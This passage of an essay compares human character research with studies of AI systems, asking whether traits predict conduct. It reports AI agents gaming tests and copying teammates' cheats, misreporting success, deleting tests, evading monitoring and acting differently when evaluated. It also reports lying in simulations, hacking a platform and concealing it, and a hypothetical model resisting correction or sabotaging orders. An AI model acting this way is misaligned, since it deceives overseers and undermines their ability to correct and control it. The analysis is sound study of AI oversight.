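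The finding about conscientiousness resembles results from the French version of Milgram's experiment and one of the paid games on power, in which conscientious people did more harm. Perhaps people need to be organised and hard-working to reach a post from which they can commit a large fraud. If so, the qualities that win someone a promotion may be poor predictors of whether she will abuse her new position.

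Researchers tested these offenders, like the rescuers, only after they had acted, and prison may have changed the offenders' answers. The comparison also leaves out executives whose crimes nobody discovered.

Using records from before a fraud avoids part of this problem. In 2015, Robert Davidson, Aiyesha Dey and Abbie Smith reported that chief executives and chief financial officers with earlier legal infractions were more likely to commit fraud. The infractions happened outside work, so this is some evidence that misconduct in one setting predicts misconduct in another, even among people with wide discretion in their jobs. But a clean record does not rule out fraud, since many executives who commit it have one.

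The same limits apply to predicting which officials will become spies. Aldrich Ames had worked at the CIA for more than twenty years when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. Colleagues knew that he drank heavily, and he had once left a briefcase of classified papers on a New York subway train. Many officers who drank too much or were careless with papers never betrayed anyone, although in Ames's case these look like clear warnings now. Ames also passed lie-detector tests in 1986 and 1991, while he was spying.

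Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and first sold secrets to the Soviet Union three years later. He spied on and off until the FBI arrested him in 2001, so for two decades his apparently good record included undetected treason. Ana Montes had already agreed to help Cuba before she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, but her background check failed to uncover this. When the CIA hired Ames, there may have been no such plan to find.

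Spying is so rare that even a good warning sign would mostly flag loyal people. In a 2017 study for the US Defense Department, Katherine Herbig counted 209 Americans involved in espionage between 1947 and 2015, or about three a year. More than four million Americans hold security clearances. Suppose half of those about to become spies had serious debts, compared with 2 per cent of everyone else. Serious debt would then be 25 times as common among future spies, yet investigators would have to examine about 80,000 people with such debts and could expect to find one or two spies a year.

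## Whether AI systems behave consistently across situations

Researchers can put an AI system through the same temptation a thousand times, erase its memory after each attempt, and count how often it gives in, which is impossible with a person. They can also put the same system into two situations and compare its conduct directly. The experimenters who studied helping and obedience mostly could not do this with people.

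### What a trait is in a language model

Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT run on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describe how training turns such a model into an assistant. The model first learns to continue books, news stories and forum posts, and to do that well it has to represent the people in them, including their aims and personalities. Developers then reinforce some replies and discourage others, so that the model settles into one character, the Assistant. The researchers argue that knowing this character's traits helps predict what the system will do in situations nobody has tested.

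Here, a trait of a language model means a pattern of behaviour that comes from training and holds across different tasks and prompts (the texts that users and developers give the model). The definition doesn't require the feelings and reasons that a virtue involves, so a model could have the trait of honesty without the virtue. Like a person, a model can also behave stably in one kind of situation without being consistent across situations. For example, it might answer the same question honestly every time but misreport its own mistakes.

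In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a standard personality questionnaire to four models and two agent frameworks, which are programs that let a model plan and act in several steps. Scores barely changed between trials under neutral conditions, but they did change when the prompt described a place, such as a bar, or an event, such as losing a job. In several of the places, the conscientiousness score of one framework, AutoGen, fell by nearly 20 points out of 60. The model it was running, GPT-4o-mini, typically lost about 2 points when tested without the framework.

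These results come from older models, and from questionnaire answers rather than conduct. The meaning of the changes is also unclear, because a model has no job to lose, and telling it that it has just lost one may amount to asking it to play someone who has.

### Irrelevant stories before a moral choice

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* by Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) is the closest counterpart to the experiments with dimes and lawnmowers. They collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures, split equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. A story might describe a picnic or a foul smell. After the story, the model read the word "Later" and then a moral choice, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run or ignore him.

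When the right choice was clear, Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, was on average more than 30 percentage points less likely to make it if an unpleasant story came before the question. Pleasant and neutral stories also made Llama choose worse. None of the models did much more than 10 points worse with unpleasant stories than with neutral ones, so most of Llama's drop came from the presence of a story rather than its mood.

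GPT-4.1, a much more capable model, was less affected. Unpleasant stories had no statistically significant effect on its judgements of other people's conduct, or on its choices in difficult dilemmas compared with no story. Size alone does not explain this, because in some model families the larger models were more sensitive. Pictures shifted the responses of the two models tested with them by less than 2 points.

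Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it. Telling it to ignore irrelevant details did not reliably help, and in two model families it made the effect larger. In the main test of moral choices, the models had to answer "A" or "B" immediately. The leading models now usually reason at length first, so the 30-point fall is a poor guide to how they would behave.

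Qwen3-4B's written reasoning suggests a further problem, because it mentions that the user might be in a bad mood and discusses what such a person would be likely to do. If the other models did the same, they were predicting how a person in a bad mood would choose, rather than choosing badly because of a bad mood of their own.

### Language models in Milgram's experiment

Early obedience experiments on models have the same ambiguity. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), a model simulated 100 participants in Milgram's experiment, and 75 of them continued to the last shock, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40. This result is mainly evidence of how the model predicted people would behave, and its training data probably included descriptions of Milgram's work.

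*Assessing Social Alignment* (2024) used prompts to give models a personality before they faced the experimenter. With no assigned personality, GPT-4o stopped at about the 29th shock level on average. It went on to about the 34th when prompted to be as disagreeable as possible, and stopped at about the 6th when prompted to be as agreeable as possible. DeepSeek V3 changed in the same direction but much less, from 35 to 25.

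In the French version of Milgram's experiment, agreeable people gave stronger shocks. GPT-4o may therefore have acted out the popular idea of an agreeable person instead of behaving as agreeable people do. Person and situation are also harder to separate in the GPT-4o experiment. A human participant brings his agreeableness into the laboratory, whereas GPT-4o's came from an instruction in the prompt, which another user could replace.

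### Cheating after a teammate has cheated

In newer experiments, researchers give models real tasks and record what the models do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied *reward hacking*, or getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is checked. Each AI agent, a model with tools for carrying out a task, received a programming problem. One of the tests of its code was wrong, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

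When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Some of that gap may arise because some problems were easier to cheat on, which would have made both agents and their teammates more likely to cheat. Vaid controlled for this by planting the cheats in the record.

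| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Irrelevant stories had little effect on GPT-4.1, but one accepted cheat raised its cheating rate by 77 percentage points. The model's resistance to one kind of influence did not predict its resistance to the other.

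Seeing a cheat accepted is a less trivial influence than a foul smell. It gives an agent some evidence that the rule no longer applies, much as a calm companion gives a bystander some evidence that nobody needs help. It also shows the agent a method that works. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. The drop suggests that agents had treated acceptance as permission, and the copying that remained gives some support to the other explanation, that the record had shown them a method.

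The agents could recognise cheating. In another experiment, a copy of GPT-5.6 Luna reviewed the submissions and approved only one of 172 cheats. Other copies then saw the cheats in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 copies cheated anyway. Many leaders in the paid games on power likewise broke a standard they had endorsed.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record. Seventy per cent did so, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. The habit mostly disappeared with the conversation in which the agent had picked it up, because the model had not changed.

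Not every model copied its teammates' cheating. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's cheat accepted 84 times, and each time it reported the faulty test instead of cheating. The experiments all used programming problems with one faulty test, so they cannot show whether the model would resist other kinds of bad example.

### Evidence that training produces broad traits

Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and the model then also expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world when asked questions unrelated to code. If a model's good conduct were a set of unconnected local traits, such narrow training should have left the rest of its conduct unchanged.

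Marks and colleagues attribute this to what the training implies about the Assistant's character. Someone who slips security flaws into a customer's program is probably malicious or careless, so the model learns to portray the Assistant as that kind of character everywhere. A variation on the experiment supports this explanation. When the training prompts asked for insecure code, so that writing it was consistent with being helpful, the model learned to write the same code but did not become broadly malicious.

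Other researchers have looked for traits inside models. In GPT-4o, one team found a pattern of internal activity that appears when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. The model misbehaved more when they strengthened this pattern and less when they suppressed it. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) found patterns for all of the Big Five traits in one small model. They compared 500 pairs of reactions, each pair containing one reaction high in the trait and one low in it, both to the same situation. The pattern they chose for conscientiousness was active in 347 of the conscientious reactions and 31 of the others, and the gap remained when they reworded the sentences. Strengthening or suppressing such patterns shifted the model's answers across a separate set of situations.

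These experiments are good evidence that models can have global traits, because one internal change affects conduct in many settings. They do not show that an unmodified model keeps its traits at the same level across settings. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, found that the internal units linked to a trait varied with the topic of conversation. In two small models, the differences between topics could be as large as the differences between traits. Similar topics activated similar units, which resembles an if-then signature, although part of the similarity may reflect the subject matter.

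A trait can also be broad without being firm, and Aristotle required both. If a little training on bad code can corrupt a model's character across situations, that character is not firm. Marks and colleagues cite research finding that emotional conversations can make a model drift away from the Assistant even without further training. They are also unsure how much of a system's behaviour the Assistant explains. If the underlying model had aims of its own and played the Assistant only to serve them, the Assistant's character would be a poor guide to what the system would do once those aims required different behaviour.

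### How much models differ

In December 2026, the testing company Gray Swan published the rates at which 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. The rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case that counted as cheating, in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

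All the models faced the same scenarios, so the differences must come from the models and the software running them. Even models from the same developer differed. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. A person's record builds up over decades, but developers replace models within months, and a successor may behave very differently.

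Gray Swan's figures are averages over 25 scenarios, and an average can hide a signature. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives a cheating rate of 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, the model that never cheated in Vaid's experiments. The model might cheat about one time in 25 whatever the task, or it might always cheat in one scenario and almost never in the other 24. In the second case, someone who knew which scenario it was could avoid the problem, but in the first case they could not.

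Other tests do not always rank models the same way. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, gives models hacking exercises with strict limits on what they may attack. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model sometimes tried to break the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, over 475 runs per model, GPT-5.5 did so 11.4 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 9.1 per cent of the time, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Yet Vaid cites a study by Hu and co-workers in which Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. If this holds up, which of the two is more honest depends on the kind of cheating.

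AISI found no clear relationship between how capable models are and how much they cheat, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. If that is right, developers can train models to be more honest, but greater capability won't necessarily make them so.

### What thousands of tests can establish

A developer can test a model in thousands of situations, chosen to be as varied as possible, and repeat each one, while an employer may see a bookkeeper in only a handful of revealing situations. The developer can therefore estimate rare misconduct much more accurately. A model that cheated 3.5 per cent of the time would match Claude Opus 5.5's record of 84 honest runs about once in 20 attempts, and would cheat 35,000 times over a million similar tasks. If the record were 10,000 honest runs, a model with the same one-in-20 chance of matching it would cheat about 300 times over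 a million tasks.

Copies of a model also share its faults. Suppose a hundred shops each hire a different bookkeeper, and each bookkeeper has a 1 per cent chance of being a person who would steal once she had the keys to the safe. On average one shop will lose its money, and it is almost impossible that all of them will. Now suppose the shops all use copies of one model, which has a 1 per cent chance of having a flaw that would make it steal in the same position. The average loss is the same, but either every shop is robbed or none is. Vaid's experiments show that real copies do not behave identically, but they are much more alike than a hundred people are.

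Thousands of tests are also less informative if the model can tell that they are tests, because it may behave well only when it is being tested. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on documents stating that it wrote code in a particular style only during evaluations. The model then used that style when it was told, or could work out, that it was being evaluated. If a model were honest only when it recognized a test, a developer could run any number of tests it recognized without learning how it behaves the rest of the time.

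Some models try to work out what a test is for, though not always well. The news site Forkast reports that in one assessment by the research group Apollo, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong in about 70 per cent of cases about what the researchers were measuring.

Asking a model about its conduct is not a reliable substitute for observing it. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning.

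Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of them and evaded monitoring in a similar share. In one session, an agent deleted a test it could not convert, then announced that it had converted the set. Such records are better evidence of how agents behave in everyday programming than staged tests are, though agents have little power in that setting.

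### From small tasks to real power

The headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) states an inference that many people draw from results like Gray Swan's. Some evidence supports it. Bad conduct learned in narrow training can spread widely to other situations, and InternetUA mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

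The reverse inference, from honesty in small tasks to honesty in large ones, is much weaker. A model that never cheats on a programming test has had little to gain by cheating, and many leaders in the paid games seem to have resisted temptation only when they had less to gain.

Developers can raise the stakes in a simulation. Marks and colleagues mention one in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business and was told to maximise profits. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. This is a useful warning, but the model may have treated the business as a game, and people can bluff and collude in games while being honest in the rest of their lives.

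Simulating great power cannot fully show how a model would behave if it had that power. If the model recognises the simulation, its conduct is evidence of how it behaves in simulations. If it doesn't, the test still covers only the kinds of power that the designers thought to include. Repeating the simulation would not solve this, just as watching employees at their desks for more days would not show who would be honest with access to the safe. A trial with real power would be more informative, but by the time a model failed, it would already have that power.

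## Arranging situations instead of relying on character

Helen's trustees can put the £2 million in an account that needs two signatures and hire an auditor. Then they don't have to find out whether she would steal the money before letting her do her job.

Situationists recommend this kind of precaution in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sceptics about character hold that apparently good character gives "very limited assurance of good conduct", and some of them also want ethics to pay less attention to character. If they are right, people should put more effort into choosing and designing situations, and less into becoming or finding someone who will act well in any situation. The advice seems even more apt for AI systems, which have shorter records than Helen and may come to hold more power. But its value depends on how well the available arrangements work,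 and some popular ones have little effect.

### Choosing a situation in advance

Doris thinks a married person whose flirtatious colleague suggests dinner should decline rather than rely on fidelity. When the invitation comes, she is sober and would give up one pleasant evening by refusing. Three hours into the dinner, refusing an affair may be much harder. Suppose one in five people who went to such a dinner would start an affair, and one in ten of those who had resolved to stay at home would go anyway. The resolution would cut the risk from 20 to 2 per cent without making anybody better at resisting temptation.

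She still needs some character to follow the advice. She has to notice the danger, admit that she might give in, and turn down something she wants, but she can do this at a moment when modest self-control is enough. The method does not help with dangers that people can't foresee or avoid. Milgram's volunteers couldn't foresee theirs because they thought they had signed up for a study of memory, and an employee whose job includes holding the keys to the safe can't avoid the opportunity to steal.

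Steven Samuels and William Casebeer, who taught at the US Air Force Academy, argued in 2005 that the psychology of situations can improve character training rather than replace it. On their view, a good institution lets people practise good conduct in surroundings that support it, and teaches them which pressures are likely to make them act badly.

A 1978 experiment gives this some support. Arthur Beaman and his co-workers taught some students about the bystander effect. Two weeks later, in what seemed to be an unrelated setting, the students came across a person who might need help while someone beside them did nothing. About 43 per cent of those who had learned about the effect helped, compared with 25 per cent of the others. The study was small, and the lesson had described almost exactly the situation the students later met. It would be harder to train people for a kind of pressure that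 no instructor has seen. If Merritt is right that virtues depend on a person's surroundings, an academy's graduates may also lose some of what they learned once they leave.

### Reminders, signatures and nudges

An easy way to redesign a situation is to remind people of their standards just before they might break them. Nina Mazar and her colleagues found that students with a chance to cheat claimed about 1.45 fewer solved problems after trying to recall the Ten Commandments than after recalling ten books. In 2018, Bruno Verschuere and colleagues published a replication from 25 laboratories. In the main analysis, which covered 4,674 people in 19 of the laboratories, those who had recalled the Commandments claimed 0.11 *more* problems than those who had recalled books, a difference that chance could easily produce.

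Having people sign a form at the top has fared no better. A *PNAS* paper on honesty pledges reported that people fill in a form more honestly if they sign it before they start. In 2020, the same researchers and two colleagues tried to repeat the finding with 1,235 people and found no effect. *PNAS* retracted the original paper in 2021.

Both remedies are *nudges*, changes in how a choice is presented that leave people's options and incentives largely the same. In a review of more than 200 studies, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues estimated that nudges change behaviour by an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) used statistical models to correct this average for journals' preference for striking results, and estimated it at 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14.

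Such corrections depend on assumptions about which results go unpublished. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided that problem by obtaining the complete trial records of two American organisations that design nudges for governments. In those records, nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in studies from academic journals. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied widely, so some nudges may work well. But most of this research concerns matters such as saving and health, and the best-known nudges for honesty have failed.

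These failures deprive situationists of an easy remedy and add to the doubts about whether trivial features of a situation have large effects on moral conduct.

### Audits and second signatures

Firmer measures change what people can do or what they risk by doing it. Benjamin Olken (2007) studied about 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Normally the government audited about 4 per cent of such projects. Olken arranged for randomly chosen villages to learn beforehand that an audit was certain. Engineers later dug into the finished roads to estimate their actual cost. The share of spending that nobody could account for was eight percentage points lower in the villages that expected an audit.

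A good deal of money still went missing. The villages that expected an audit also gave more of the paid work to relatives of local officials, which suggests that some people switched to a kind of favouritism that auditors were less likely to punish.

Danish tax audits show that the same person's honesty can depend on the opportunity to cheat. Henrik Kleven and colleagues (2011) analysed audits of more than 40,000 taxpayers. People evaded almost no tax on income that an employer or bank had already reported to the authorities, but considerably more on income that only they reported. Reports from employers and banks reduce the opportunity to cheat even for dishonest taxpayers, because a false figure would not match them, whereas a moral reminder leaves that opportunity unchanged.

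Requiring a second person's approval may not prevent dishonesty when both people gain from it. In an experiment by Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi (2015), two people each rolled a die in private. The first reported a number, and the second saw that report before giving their own. Both earned money if the numbers matched, so each gained by letting the other's lie stand, though either could have spoiled it. Honest reports would have matched about 17 per cent of the time, but participants reported a match 82 per cent of the time.

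A second signature therefore protects the charity only if at least one signatory is honest. The chance of that follows the same formula as the chance that at least one of several independent bystanders helps. If 40 per cent of possible signatories are honest, as in the die experiments, two signatures give a 64 per cent chance of including an honest one. If 90 per cent are honest, the chance is 99 per cent. The rule adds a lot of protection when a moderate share of people are honest, but none when nobody is. It also protects the charity less than the formula implies if Helen picks a friend as the second signatory.

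### Safety roles in teams of AI agents

A developer who is unsure of a model's character can take similar precautions. He can give it access only to what it needs for the task, divide the work among several agents, and prevent the agents from tampering with the controls that stop them. But dividing the work can make things worse, much as adding bystanders can make it less likely that anyone helps.

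*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model, one as project manager and eight as programmers. In one task they had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The instructions set two goals, to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Meeting the first goal meant catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, which would cost at least $1,445 a patient. Every program therefore had to leave more cases untreated or exceed the budget, and the researchers recorded which it did.

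Teams sacrificed more lives than single agents did. The team's programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's, and the gap was 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 with Claude Opus 4.7, and about one with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Since the team and the single agent ran on the same model, the gap must come from how the researchers organised the work. This shows a situation's influence more directly than most experiments on people can.

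The size of the gap on one task also poorly predicted its size on the next. When the agents built a news recommender that had to trade off misinformation against popularity, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at 3 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, which also discourages people in a group from helping. Each programmer wrote one part of the program, so nobody might check whether the whole program left sick patients untreated. They used another model to read the agents' working records and note whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much each arrangement raised the share of cases caught, compared with an ordinary team, and how much of that gain remained after accounting for these three steps.

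| Arrangement | Gain over an ordinary team (points) | Gain left after allowing for the three steps |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent | 24 | 4 |
| A group chat | 13 (not significant) | 3 (not significant) |
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| A written safety specification | 15 | 14 |
| Safety lead and written specification | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. Naming a safety lead helped on average, but unevenly with two of the five models. Only a lead combined with a written specification reliably brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent. Having agents review one another's work did not, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems. Telling all the programmers that they were each personally responsible for safety did not reliably work either, which fits the research on bystanders.

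The explanation is less certain than the effect. The model that read the records had each run's outcome, which may have biased its reading, although it had to quote evidence. On the news task, the three steps explained the gap clearly for only one model. The score also rewards caution without limit, since a program that treated every patient would catch every case. All five models were Anthropic's, so teams of other companies' models might respond differently.

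Srinivasan and colleagues also tested teams of AI agents writing consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, such as one that wanted to evade sanctions. With Claude Opus 4.1, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the proposals' ethical scores above those of a single agent.

In all these tests, the lead was another copy of the model that had neglected safety as an ordinary team member. The new role made it act better, as situationists would expect. But the role presumably worked because the model was inclined to protect patients once that was its job. Naming a lead would do little for a team of agents that did not care whether patients died, or that readily copied one another's cheating.

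### Training a model to accept control

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for the AI models it builds itself. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the code's single overriding objective is for humans to keep meaningful control over AI. This continues an aim of Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, which proposes very capable systems that stay within limits and do not have "high degrees of autonomy".

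*Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes the code's main requirements. A model must work within the bounds its operators set, and may not expand its own goals or resist when authorised people correct it or shut it down. If it passes work to other agents, they must observe limits at least as strict and obey shutdown instructions too. *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) adds that a model must treat any breach of the code as a failure, a rule aimed at systems that go to dangerous lengths to finish a task.

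Microsoft plans to use a revised version of these rules to train its models from 2027, so accepting shutdown would become a trait of the model and not just an arrangement around it. A trained willingness to let people use an off switch is part of the model's character, unlike a switch that cuts the power whatever the model does, which is part of its situation. That willingness might be as local as a clerk's honesty at her desk. A model could accept shutdown in thousands of tests where resistance was pointless and still resist in the first situation where it could succeed.

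Microsoft has therefore chosen to rely on a deferential character rather than one that exercises independent moral judgement. This may be sensible, because a model that lets people correct it gives them a chance to repair its other faults. They would still need switches and restricted access in case the training failed.

### The case for relying on AI character

In *The importance of AI character*, written for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue that deciding what character AI systems should have is among the most valuable work people can do today. By character they mean stable dispositions that shape how a system behaves in ethically significant situations. Their definition also covers the standing instructions and filters that developers put around a model, and even a group of AIs that works as one. By the same reasoning, a safety lead would count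 as part of a team's character, so their position is closer to the situationists' than the title suggests.

Their main argument is that AI systems will advise leaders, run organisations and make decisions in situations where their instructions are missing or contradictory, and that nobody can design an arrangement for each of these in advance. One example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who received a satellite warning of an American nuclear attack in 1983. Protocol required him to report it, and a report would very likely have led to full retaliation. He judged correctly that the alarm was false and did not pass it on. In an imagined case, a general planning a coup tells an AI to build a regiment loyal only to him. An AI that obeys any instruction not forbidden by a rule might comply, while one with a better character would refuse.

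But people remember Petrov because he was right. If an officer trusted his own judgement and ignored a real warning, people would cite him as a reason for stricter protocols. MacAskill and Davidson acknowledge a similar danger in AI. They imagine a model of exemplary character that sabotages a military operation it reasonably thinks is unjust. The government then replaces it with a model that simply follows orders. In their better version, the model also follows clear rules that both political parties helped to write.

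They think the most serious objection is that competition and human instructions will leave AI character with little effect. Companies will build what customers want, and someone bent on seizing power will ignore a model's protests or retrain it. They answer that companies with different cultures succeed, and that people often give instructions without knowing exactly what they want. Market pressure also has little influence on how a model would behave in a rare event such as a constitutional crisis, so a developer could improve that behaviour at almost no cost.

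This is a good reason to think character will matter, but developers have the least evidence about how a model will behave in rare events. A system's character is no easier to verify when much depends on it, and the high stakes may be a reason to rely less on character.

An online essay, *Aligning to Virtues*, argues more specifically for giving AIs virtues such as integrity and kindness. An AI that pursues fixed goals has a reason to seek power to achieve them. Rigid rules forbid too much or too little, because an act that is harmless when one AI does it may be very harmful when a million do. An obedient AI will harm other people if its user tells it to, so people will fight over who controls it. Virtues are more flexible. An AI that only follows a rule against lying may still mislead people, but an honest one will try to make sure they understand it correctly. Aristotelians make the same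 point about practical wisdom in new situations.

The essay's critics reply that people agree on the names of the virtues but not on what those virtues require. One critic asks to whom or what an AI should be dutiful, since it could be dutiful to the best people or the worst.

The essay also proposes that a virtuous AI would be better at keeping its values when someone tried to train it to do harm. That would protect the public if someone stole the model. But if the original training had gone slightly wrong, the same firmness would stop the developers from correcting it. Microsoft's code takes the opposite approach and forbids resistance to correction. Firmness is an advantage only if the system is already good, and the essay concedes that its approach makes it harder to tell whether training has succeeded.

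### When an agent can change its own situation

Situational arrangements restrain an agent only as long as it cannot change them. They are therefore less reliable with more powerful agents, because power is largely the ability to change one's situation.

Suppose a purely selfish treasurer can steal a sum *g*. If she is caught, she has to return it and also loses something worth *L* to her, such as her career and her freedom. If the chance of detection is *q*, she expects to gain (1 − *q*)*g* and to lose *qL*. Checks therefore deter her only if

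*q* > *g* / (*g* + *L*)

Let *L* be £500,000. A 0.4 per cent chance of detection is enough to stop her from stealing £2,000, but stopping her from stealing £2 million requires a chance above 80 per cent. Promotion can also make detection less likely, since she may now choose the auditor, and a ruler who controls the courts has little to lose even if everyone finds out. An agent without scruples therefore needs stricter checks as its power grows, but it also becomes more able to escape them.

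AI systems have already interfered with checks of this kind. BNN Bloomberg reports that about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and sometimes tried to hide what they had done. A more capable system might copy itself out of its developer's reach or persuade the people in charge not to switch it off.

Arrangements also need people to maintain them. Auditors have to refuse bribes, and trustees have to read the audit. Sometimes an institution produces a good result only because someone in it disobeys. MacAskill and Davidson describe how the leaders of the 1991 coup in Moscow ordered special forces to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering. The commanders refused, although military discipline required them to attack, and the coup collapsed.

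Defenders of situation design can accept all of this, because good character and well-arranged situations can each reduce the need for the other. A treasurer who might steal after five years in sole charge may be honest enough in her first week to accept an independent auditor. Like the guest who declines dinner, she makes the decision while it is still easy. If she cannot later dismiss the auditor, her modest honesty at the start can keep her from stealing long after it would have failed by itself. A developer might likewise train a model to accept oversight and also prevent it from removing that oversight, so that the failure of one safeguard would not be enough to cause a disaster.

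The combination has a drawback. If a treasurer knows that someone checks every payment, her honest conduct gives the trustees little evidence of her character. They could learn more by giving her discretion over a small budget and checking it later without warning. If nothing was missing, they could enlarge the budget. Developers can extend an AI system's powers in the same way. The method is safe only while they can take back what they have given, so they cannot use it to decide whether to grant a power that they could never withdraw.
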